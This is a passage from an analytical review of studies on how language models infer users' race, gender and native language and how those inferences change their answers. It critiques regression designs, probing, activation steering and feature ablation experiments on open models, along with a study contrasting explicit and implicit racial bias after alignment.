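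In seven of the nine rows, the effect of readability runs in the opposite direction from the main regression, which gives reason to doubt these estimates. The direction probably changes because the AAVE regression has no prompt fixed effects, so it compares different questions with each other. GPT-5.2 said "yes" seven points more often when a legal question was harder to read, probably because the law more often favors the user in problems that take longer words to describe, rather than because of the reading difficulty itself.

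The same problem affects the estimates for the guess. A better analysis would measure the change in the answer between each SAE request and its AAVE version, then test whether the change is larger when the model guesses that the writer of the AAVE version is Black. This would largely cancel out the effect of topic, although the guess would still not be randomly assigned.

### Can both studies be right?

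Tonneau and colleagues emphasize the model's guess and the prompt's readability, while Neplenbroek and colleagues emphasize topic. These conclusions are compatible because the studies used different cues and predictors. Tonneau and colleagues combined names, dialect, explicit statements and earlier conversations, and measured the guess but not the topic. Neplenbroek and colleagues studied only earlier conversations, and measured the topic but left the guess out of their regression.

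Race guesses can explain little of the effect of earlier conversations, because LLaMA almost always guessed "White" after one, whoever had written it, while the advice changed a lot from one conversation to the next. Guesses about age, gender or income might vary more, but neither study tested whether they predict the advice. But when users state their race explicitly, the model nearly always identifies it, and there is no earlier conversation whose topic could explain the difference in advice.

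The 77.5% figure also doesn't show that topic is a better explanation than the model's guess. For LLaMA's salary advice, the regression by Tonneau and colleagues accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation between versions of the same request. But they tried to predict individual answers, which were partly random because of the models' settings. Neplenbroek and colleagues removed that randomness and predicted the average of 50 answers, which is much easier.

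In their revised paper, Tonneau and colleagues accept that topic is an important predictor after an earlier conversation, and say that there are probably other influences still to be found. Their data could help separate topic from group. They arranged the Community Alignment conversations in sets of four, one each from a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman, all with the same opening request, but did not match the PRISM conversations by topic. If differences in topic produce the racial gaps, the gaps should be smaller after the matched conversations, although later messages in those conversations can still differ.

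A direct comparison would put both the topic and the model's guess into one regression on the same conversations. For race, this would need conversations that lead the model to guess "Black" much more often than those in PRISM do. Conversations full of stereotypical topics can do this for some models, but then the topic and the guess change together, so it is hard to tell from the regression which affects the answer.

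## What happens when a user states one identity and the conversation suggests another?

In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, when a user stated their race, LLaMA-3.1 almost always guessed that same race, so we can't tell from its answers whether a guess overrides a statement. Testing this requires a conversation that suggests a different group from the one the user has stated.

A man might tell a chatbot his gender and then talk about clothing design. If the model relies only on his statement, he should get the same answers as a man who talked about movies. If it relies only on the conversation, he should get the same answers as a woman who talked about clothing design. Answers in between would mean that both have some influence. The topic could also change the answers directly, so the test also needs to measure which gender the model guesses.

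### A man who likes clothing design

Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025) simulated this situation with templated conversations. The user opens with a line such as "Hello, I'm a man" and then brings up something stereotypically female in each of six rounds. In the comparison conversations, the user gives the same kind of introduction but then brings up neutral topics. The study paired a stated group with stereotypes about a different group in 30 combinations, with 250 conversations for each.

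The table shows the results for men after six rounds, with neutral topics before the arrow and stereotypically female topics after it.

| Measure | Gemma 2 9B | LLaMA-3.1 8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe reads male | 99.8% → 55.8% | 92.8% → 60.6% | 81.2% → 42.2% |
| Probe reads female | 0.2% → 41.4% | 1.4% → 28.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Male has lowest surprisal | 99.6% → 51.2% | 65.2% → 31.2% | 99.6% → 85.6% |
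| Female has lowest surprisal | 0.4% → 50.4% | 36.4% → 69.2% | 0.4% → 14.4% |
| Indirect answers name only men | 56.5% → 46.4% | 66.3% → 63.3% | 33.8% → 32.2% |
| Indirect answers name only women | 0.6% → 8.6% | 0% → 3.4% | 3.0% → 6.3% |

The topics clearly affected Gemma's internal state, but its probe still favored the stated gender. LLaMA's probe did too, even for women who talked about stereotypically male things, the group it got wrong most often (38.6% wrong, 55.0% right). LLaMA looks much worse when measured by surprisal, but that measure leans toward "female" in LLaMA anyway, since it indicated the female group in every neutral conversation where the user stated no gender.

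OLMo2's probe failed differently, because its male readings fell by almost half but none became female. The lost readings must have become "non-binary" or "no information" instead. The conversation weakened the effect of the stated gender without replacing it with the stereotyped one. The probe may also have missed gender information that the model still represented. For women who talked about neutral topics, it read "female" only 8.9% of the time, while surprisal favored the female group in 99.6% of the same conversations.

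### Where the stereotype won

Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one in ten of the 30 pairings. Eight of these involved race, and the other two involved non-binary users. In nine of the ten, the probe predicted the stereotyped group 56.4% to 74.2% of the time and the stated group 23.9% to 39.3%. The gap was largest for Black users with stereotypically Hispanic topics. In the tenth pairing, Asian users with stereotypically Black topics, the two groups were nearly tied. Stereotypically White topics had little effect, and the probe still predicted the stated race at least 89.8% of the time.

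Results from the other two models give much less support to the claim that stereotypes override stated identity. LLaMA's probe favored the stereotyped group in one pairing, White users with stereotypically Asian topics, but it also classified those users as Asian about a quarter of the time when they discussed neutral topics. OLMo2's probe favored the stereotyped group in two pairings, but in both it mostly failed to detect the stated group even after neutral topics.

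Stating a group usually made users less likely to be misclassified because of stereotyped topics. When the topics were stereotypically female, Gemma's probe classified users who had stated no gender as female 92.6% of the time, compared with 41.4% for users who had said they were men. When the topics were stereotypically Hispanic, LLaMA's probe classified users as Hispanic 53.8% of the time if they had stated no group, and 1% of the time or less if they had said they were Black or Asian.

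Gender in LLaMA is an odd exception. Stereotypically male topics produced a "male" reading 10.9% of the time when the user stated no identity, but 38.6% of the time when the user said she was a woman.

The probe's "no information" option may explain this. When a user says nothing about gender, the probe can output that option. Once she has mentioned her gender, that option becomes much less likely, so any probability the probe doesn't assign to her gender has to go to another one.

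### From the internal reading to the visible answer

Gemma's visible answers followed the stereotypes far less than its probe did. When Black users had talked about stereotypically Hispanic things, the probe classified them as Hispanic 74.2% of the time. But in response to indirect questions, such as a request for authors from the user's ethnic background, Gemma named only the Hispanic group 1.8% of the time and only the Black group 46.2% of the time. Answers that the keyword count missed are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

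Gender was the only attribute for which stereotypes consistently changed what Gemma wrote. In the four gender pairings, 7.8% to 26.3% of its indirect answers named only the stereotyped gender, a rise of 7.8 to 20.3 percentage points over neutral topics. When users said they were men or women, the answers still named the stated gender about five times as often as the stereotyped one. Gemma named only the stereotyped gender most often when non-binary users raised stereotypically female topics. In that pairing, 26.3% of the answers named only women and 31.4% named only the non-binary group.

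LLaMA showed no such pattern across a whole attribute, but it had isolated lapses. When White users had discussed stereotypically Hispanic things, 11.4% of its indirect answers named only the Hispanic group, up from none.

When asked directly about the user's identity, the models almost never named the group that the conversation stereotypically suggested. Gemma never named it, LLaMA did so in at most 0.4% of answers for any pairing of stated and suggested groups, and OLMo2 in at most 5.6%. But Gemma became less likely to repeat the identity the user had stated. It correctly named the race of Black users 71.6% of the time after neutral topics and 18.0% of the time after stereotypically Hispanic ones.

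A mistaken guess can't be the whole reason for that drop. Stereotypically White topics also lowered the figure to 33.6%, although the probe's output was still "Black" 97.0% of the time. The neutral conversations draw on only six items and never mention character traits, so they differ from the others in more than stereotypes. Conversations full of stereotypes about the user's own group would have been a useful second comparison.

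These results come from templated conversations with small models released in 2024. Using the wrong pronoun for someone who has stated their gender is a real error, but we can't tell from counting these errors whether the user would get worse medical or salary advice. Adding the advice questions from Tonneau and colleagues to the end of these conversations would test that directly.

### When the voice and the words disagree

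Speech models allow a related test, because a speaker's voice can suggest one gender and the words another. In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) had synthetic male and female voices read first-person passages on stereotypically masculine, feminine or neutral themes. The passages never gave the speaker's gender, and five models had to state it in one word. The table shows how often they got it wrong.

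| Model | Voice and theme agree | Neutral theme | Clash, English | Clash, Spanish | Clash, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 2% | 29% | 100% | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0% | 3% | 20% | 55% | 50% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36% | 48% | 55% | 44% | 75% |
| Kimi-Audio | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Step-Audio-2 | 3% | 27% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

The neutral passages are a better check than the first column on whether a model can use the voice. Liu and colleagues argue that the low error rates in the first column show that the models detect the voice and then override it, but voice and theme agree there, so a model that ignored the voice and guessed from the theme would also do well. Gemini was wrong on only 3% of the neutral passages, so it could evidently use the voice, and its errors on the clashing passages are good evidence of overriding. GPT-4o-audio was wrong on 29% of the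 neutral passages, which suggests that it picked up the voice less reliably.

Kimi-Audio followed the voice every time in English and Spanish, so the paper's claim that every model decides from the content and not the voice is too strong. Each clash figure comes from about 20 recordings, with one male and one female voice per language.

No speaker in this experiment states a gender, so both of the conflicting cues are implicit. An explicit label may be harder to override. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) gave eight speech models either a voice alone or a voice with a written label for the speaker's group. Adding the label made responses more stereotyped, and it also helped the models tailor their answers when users asked for that. But the label always matched the voice, so the study can't show which one the models would follow if the two conflicted.

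Text about other people offers a closer parallel. *ProText* (2026) reports that models misgendered the person described in fewer than 5% of cases when pronouns indicated the person's gender, whatever noun the text used for them. Misgendering was common when the text gave no explicit gender. Models therefore seem to follow pronouns rather than stereotypes about occupations, at least when the person isn't the user.

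Two hints can also weaken each other when they don't contradict. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, combined hints about different attributes, such as race and gender, in requests for movie recommendations. Across five models, the combined hints changed the recommendations 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects. A hint's weaker effect in a mixed conversation therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has rejected it.

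### True and false labels for native speakers

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, compared true and false labels on the same prompts. They collected 12,519 contributions to prompts for ten tasks from 124 people with different native languages. They then added an instruction to respond as if the user were a native or a non-native English speaker. The table gives accuracy on the classification tasks with objectively correct answers.

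| Model | Native writer, native label | Native writer, non-native label | Non-native writer, native label | Non-native writer, non-native label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87% | 85% | 86% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88% | 63% | 87% | 63% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 83% | 83% | 83% | 82% |

Sonnet's accuracy depended almost entirely on the label. Without a label, it scored 87% for both native and non-native writers. Calling the writer non-native lowered its score to 63%, whether or not the label was true. This is the opposite of the override claim, since the explicit label outweighed whatever the writing suggested.

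The drop is weaker evidence about Sonnet's reasoning than it seems. With the non-native label, Sonnet answered 668 prompts in Spanish and a few dozen in other languages, regardless of the writer's native language. Haiku's errors often came from explaining the options instead of giving only the answer, which the automatic scoring counted as wrong. These are failures to answer in the expected form, though users would still notice them.

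The writers' own text also gave the model few cues to their identity that could conflict with the label. In eight of the ten tasks, their contributions averaged 15 words or fewer, and most of the writers reported having advanced English. The label was also an instruction to the model, which probably affects its response more than a remark by the user would.

In a separate run, Reusens and colleagues asked each model to guess whether the writer was a native speaker and then do the task "taking this information into account". Accuracy fell for both groups. GPT-4o dropped from 94% to 85% for native writers and from 93% to 84% for non-native ones, so the gap stayed the same. The gap grew noticeably only for GPT-3.5, from one point to three.

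The cases where models correctly guessed whether a writer was native don't consistently support Reusens and colleagues' conclusion that recognizing a writer as non-native makes a model's answers worse. In these cases, GPT-4o scored 82% for both groups, and Haiku scored 66% for non-native writers and 47% for native writers. These cases are also few and unrepresentative, because the models often gave no definite guess. GPT-4o guessed correctly for only 550 of the 12,519 prompts. No run combined a guess with a label that contradicted it, so the study can't show which of the two a model would follow.

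## Does changing the guess inside the model change the answer?

Researchers can avoid the problems of regression by steering an open model, which means changing its internal activity while it processes a prompt. The steered and unsteered runs use the same prompt, so its topic, dialect and readability can't explain any difference in the answers.

Steering is close to the intervention that Jin and colleagues described in 2024 but considered beyond the methods of the time. That same year, Chen, Wu and colleagues used probes to steer a chatbot's representation of its user (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*), and later studies built on their method.

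### How steering works

Steering with a probe takes four steps:

1. Fit a linear probe to the model's activity on texts from users whose group the researcher knows.
2. Take the probe's weights for one group, such as "male". There is one weight for each number in the layer's activity, so the weights define a direction in which the activity can move.
3. While the model processes a new prompt, add a multiple of that direction at chosen layers.
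4. Let the model generate its answer, and compare it with the unsteered one.

If *h* is the activity at a layer, *w* is the list of weights and *N* is the strength of the push, the new activity is

$$h' = h + N w$$

Suppose a layer's activity is two numbers, (2, 1), and the weights for "male" are (0.5, −1). The probe's score for "male" is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0. A push with *N* = 2 changes the activity to (3, −1) and the score to 2.5. A push in this direction always raises the score, so a higher score is not evidence that the model uses the direction. Researchers also have to check whether the model's output changes. Some check only which group the model names, while others look at what it recommends.

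In their 2025 study, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered ten of the later layers in each model and chose the steering strengths based on the quality of the resulting text. They used a strength of 1 for LLaMA-3.1 8B, 2 for OLMo2-7B and 200 for Gemma 2 9B, whose probe weights were about 100 times smaller.

According to *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, a web page about the 2024 work by Chen and colleagues, the probes that read the user's attributes most accurately did not give the most effective control, so the researchers trained a separate set for steering. The most accurate probes may have been less effective because a probe can read a group from activity that has little effect on what the model writes.

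### Steering that changes the named group

Neplenbroek and colleagues steered models toward the user's stated group in conversations where the user had stated one group and then talked about things stereotypical of another. They report that the stated group then had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations, though their detailed results contain five exceptions among 90 combinations of model, stated group and stereotyped group. The two lowest figures, 52.8% and 55.2%, were for non-binary users of LLaMA, but both were more than 20 points higher than without steering.

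The table shows the share of answers to indirect questions that named only the stated group, before and after steering.

| Stated group, topics | Gemma 2 9B | LLaMA-3.1 8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, stereotypically female | 46.4% → 81.4% | 63.3% → 65.8% | 32.2% → 83.0% |
| Non-binary, stereotypically female | 31.4% → 76.1% | 69.1% → 61.5% | 60.4% → 75.5% |
| Black, stereotypically Hispanic | 46.2% → 85.3% | 74.8% → 90.8% | 46.5% → 79.6% |
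| Hispanic, stereotypically Asian | 83.2% → 89.0% | 87.2% → 78.5% | 55.1% → 49.4% |

Steering usually helped, but not always. LLaMA's drop for Hispanic users may come partly from the keyword count, which misses replies in Spanish. If steering made LLaMA reply in Spanish more often, steering would look less effective than it was.

In this experiment, Neplenbroek and colleagues measured only which group the model named. They did not test whether steering would change the quality of the model's answers or a salary recommendation.

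Steering too strongly made the text incoherent. The researchers asked Gemma for a story about the user's favorite hobby and steered it toward "male". At a strength of 200, it wrote a normal story about a man called Michael tending his garden. At 500, the hero sat in his "working son", and at the highest strength the text repeated phrases about a son. The word "son" probably comes from the introductions used to fit the probe, in which some of the male users called themselves "a son". The direction for "male" therefore seems to include some vocabulary from those introductions.

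Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also steered toward particular groups, using the probes they had fitted to explicit statements. They asked four open models to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, whether the user was called Luna or Max, and whether the user lived in Manhattan or the South Bronx. They asked each question 100 times at each steering strength. As they steered more strongly along the race direction, the answers shifted from one country to the other. The gender and class directions had similar effects on the answers about name and neighborhood.

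These results are good evidence that the directions affect guesses about the user, but the measured outcome is again only a guess. The paper describes the third question as a neighborhood recommendation, although it asks where the user lives now. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also studied career advice, but only by comparing prompts, without steering. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, one of the models that gave career advice, has open weights, so they could have steered it from male to female and asked the same career questions.

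### Why "no information" is a poor target

Stopping a model from guessing the user's group might keep stereotypes from misleading it. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried this by pushing the models toward the probe's "no information" category in conversations where the user had stated no group.

Changing the guess mostly failed to make the answers less stereotyped. After stereotypically Hispanic topics, the share of LLaMA's indirect answers that named only the Hispanic group rose from 34.3% to 42.0%. After stereotypically Black topics, the share of OLMo2's that named only the Black group rose from 32.5% to 43.8%. Gemma's answers named the stereotyped gender less often, but only by 5.5 percentage points for women and 7.1 for men.

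A likely explanation is that the probe learned "no information" from short introductions such as "Hello, how are you?", so the direction may represent an opening greeting better than a user whose group is unknown. Adding the direction also leaves in place the activity that represents Hispanic food and music, and the model can still use the earlier conversation when it writes a story about the user's culture.

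### Steering that changes recommendations

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You?*, tested whether a model's internal representation of a user affects its response to an ordinary request. They used causal mediation analysis, which divides a cue's effect into the part that passes through that representation and the part that doesn't. They first measured how a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status affected the internal activity of several open chatbots. Then they changed that activity directly and compared the responses to 120 requests.

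Steering had the same effects on the responses as stating the user's attributes in the prompt. The prices of the items a model suggested also rose gradually as the researchers pushed its guess about the user toward higher socioeconomic status. In two examples on the web page about their earlier work, LLaMa2Chat recommended more expensive New York apartments and cars as the push toward "upper class" grew stronger, although the chat history stayed the same.

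These examples are much better evidence than a change in the group a model names, because they show a change in what it recommends. They make it hard to argue that a model's representation of the user never affects its response. But the direction may represent expensive things as well as wealthy users, because language models wrote the conversations used to fit the probes, and a model playing a rich person probably mentions luxuries. One could check this by asking the steered model to recommend an apartment for someone else. If the price rises as much as it does for the user, steering has probably changed more than the model's guess about the user.

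A strong push on the model's internal guess can show that the guess affects the answer without showing that it explains much of the difference between the answers real users get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that talking to a wealthy user raises the internal score for status by 1 unit, while a push of 10 units raises the recommended rent by $1,000. If the effect is proportional, the change in the score from the conversation itself would raise the rent by only about $100.

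### Removing a cue's direction

Yan and colleagues instead removed a direction inside the model. GPT-4o wrote their conversations in matched versions, with and without hints about the user's race, gender or age, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games. No user stated a group, and every conversation ended with the same request for five movies.

To find the direction for an attribute, they subtracted the model's activity after the neutral version from its activity after the version with hints, then averaged the difference over many conversations. Where the conversation also contained hints about a second attribute, they removed the part of the direction that the two attributes shared. They then altered the activity with

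$$h' = h - \alpha\,(v \cdot h)\,v$$

Here *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *v · h* measures how much of the activity lies along it. A strength of *α* = 1 removes that part exactly. At *α* = 5, the highest strength tested, the part becomes −4 times its original value, which is a strong push in the opposite direction.

GPT-4o labeled each recommended movie by the group it was associated with. In seven of 18 tests, the share of movies labeled for the target attribute fell significantly at the strength that worked best. The table shows these seven falls in percentage points. An asterisk means the fall was also significant with exact removal.

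| Model | Target | Other hints present | Exact removal | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Race | Age | −5.9* | −13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Race | Gender | −1.9* | −9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gender | Age | +1.8 | −3.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Gender | Race | −0.9 | −16.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Gender | Age | −0.5 | −3.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Age | Gender | −1.1* | −2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Race | Gender | −1.7 | −3.0 |

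The first row is the most convincing. Exact removal lowered the share of movies labeled for race by 5.9 points, or about three of the 50 movies in ten lists of five. In a rerun, removing a random direction with a change of the same size raised the share by 0.9 points, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the fall. Mistral's fall of 16.9 points, the largest in the study, almost disappears with exact removal. That fall is evidence that pushing the model away from gendered content changes its recommendations, but only weak evidence that the hints had been acting through this direction.

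Steering often worked better than asking the model to ignore demographics. That instruction lowered Qwen's share of race-labeled movies by 4.9 points in the first case and 4.4 in the second. On Mistral, the instruction sometimes made the recommendations more stereotypical. Steering had a small effect on general ability. At the highest strength, accuracy on a sample of general-knowledge questions fell by at most 2.8 points.

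Yan and colleagues do not claim that the models first infer an identity and then act on it. Their directions come from hints such as Kwanzaa, so they include the topic as well as any guess about race. A direction based on plain statements of identity would be a better test, and they tried one as a check. Removing it also moved the recommendations away from the target attribute in all nine comparisons, but in eight the effect was smaller than with the direction from the hints. This is some evidence that hints and statements share an internal representation that affects recommendations. It isn't conclusive, because these comparisons used the best strength for each direction, and strong pushes in random directions also changed the content of the recommendations.

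None of these studies steered a model's representation of race and then asked for medical, legal or salary advice. LLaMA-3.1 and OLMo2 are open, so researchers could run the requests from Tonneau and colleagues while steering that representation toward "Black" and then toward "White". The wording of the weight-loss request, for example, would stay the same, so any difference in the rate of "yes" answers would have to come from the steering.

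### Recognizing a group without stereotyping it

A model might recognize a person's group without that affecting its answer to an unrelated question. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, looked for signs of this in Gemma 2 9B. They asked the model to match names with races or genders, where the group is relevant, and to match professions with races or genders, where any consistent pattern is a stereotype.

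They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how much each contributed to the model's answers in the name task and set the top 100 in each layer to zero. Removing the race features reduced stereotyping of professions by 34.2% and accuracy on names by only 2.1%. Removing the gender features reduced stereotyping by 6.1% and raised accuracy on names by 0.8%.

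The stereotyping score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even split among the groups:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_{\text{groups}} P \log \frac{P}{R}$$

*P* is the share of answers that assign a profession to a group, and *R* is the share that group would get in an even split. If Gemma labeled engineers White 70% of the time and each of the three other groups 10% of the time, the score would be about 0.45. Reducing that score by 34.2% would be like lowering the White share to about 61%, which would leave the stereotype weaker but still strong.

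These results suggest that recognizing a group and stereotyping it depend on partly different mechanisms. If the same is true of guesses about users, a developer may be able to reduce the effect of race on the model's advice without removing the model's information about race.

But the separation was far from complete. Removing only the features that two selection methods agreed on increased racial stereotyping by over 95%. Removing a different set lowered accuracy on names by 14.5% and barely reduced stereotyping. Shan and Mueller conclude that the mechanisms are independent, yet they also describe racial bias as deeply entangled with recognition. The second description fits their race results better. It is also odd that accuracy on names held up after the removal of the features that contributed most to it. Gemma may have several ways to recognize a name, in which case the result reflects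 that redundancy as much as separate mechanisms.

The outcome in this study is a word association. Nobody asked for advice, and the names did not belong to users.

### Is less awareness of race fairer?

Making a model less aware of race, so that its guesses about race don't affect its answers, might sometimes backfire. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports one possible case. It compares the base version of Llama 3 70B with the aligned version, which was trained further to be helpful and safe.

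In the explicit test, each model rated its agreement with statements linking "black" to negative words, guilt or weapons. In the implicit test, it matched "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". The aligned model agreed with 8.1% of the explicit statements, compared with 49.6% for the base model. But it linked "black" to the negative words in 91.4% of the implicit tests, compared with 64.1% for the base model and 50% for random matching.

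Sun and colleagues suggest that the aligned model read "black" as a color, so its safety training had no effect. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, they found that the aligned version represented "black" and "white" in the implicit test more as colors than as races, while the base version represented both meanings about equally. They then took the model's internal activity for the two words in the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted it into the implicit test. This lowered the share of biased matches in the aligned version from 97.3% to 71.2%.

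Fine-tuning reduced it further, to 42.4%, but this tests awareness less directly. At least some of the 431 training examples answered a question about "black" and "white" with a statement about racial disparities, so the model could have learned both to read the words as races and to discuss discrimination.

Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. A model that matches "black" with "guilty" is therefore counted as biased even if it reads "black" as a color, though it may not have treated a Black person unfairly. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake, which clearly refer to people, the aligned model made the biased match only 38.5% of the time. Their main result concerns an ambiguous word and may not apply to a model's guess about its user.

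Even so, the intervention is good evidence that greater awareness of race can reduce a racial association. This fits Hofmann and colleagues' dialect study, in which GPT-4 described African Americans favorably when the prompt named them but linked AAVE to negative traits. A developer who suppressed the model's guess about race might remove the signal that makes it cautious and leave the negative associations with dialect in place.

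Some guesses also help the user. Yan and colleagues point out that a model may recommend age-appropriate movies because a conversation suggests the user is a child. Removing the direction for age could remove that protection along with the stereotypes. Whether less guessing is fairer therefore depends on whether the group is relevant to the request and on what else would influence the answer without the guess.

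### What steering can't settle

A direction for one trait may also capture other traits that tend to occur with it. In the text that models learn from, race is associated with income, neighborhood and dialect, so a push toward "Black" may also be a push toward "poor". Researchers can check this by measuring how a push along one direction changes the probe readings for other attributes. They can also fit probes to balanced examples, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did with equal numbers of rich and poor users of each race. This should reduce the overlap, though a model may still use similar activity to represent both traits.

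A push can also produce activity that no real prompt would cause. Keeping the push weak enough that the text stays readable is only a rough safeguard, because a model can write fluently in a very unusual internal state. A better safeguard would be to measure how far real prompts move the activity along the direction and keep the push within that range. Sun and colleagues reduced the problem by inserting activity from a real phrase, although that activity may still be unusual in its new context.

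When steering has no effect, the researchers may have chosen the wrong layers. Sun and colleagues found that inserting activity linked to race into Llama 3 8B worked best in the early layers and did almost nothing after layer 18 of 32. Neplenbroek and colleagues steered layers 20 to 29 of the closely related LLaMA-3.1 8B. The model may already have interpreted the conversation by then, which could be another reason the push toward "no information" failed.

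Only OpenAI can run these tests on a closed model such as GPT-5.2. Everyone else can only change the prompt and compare the answers.
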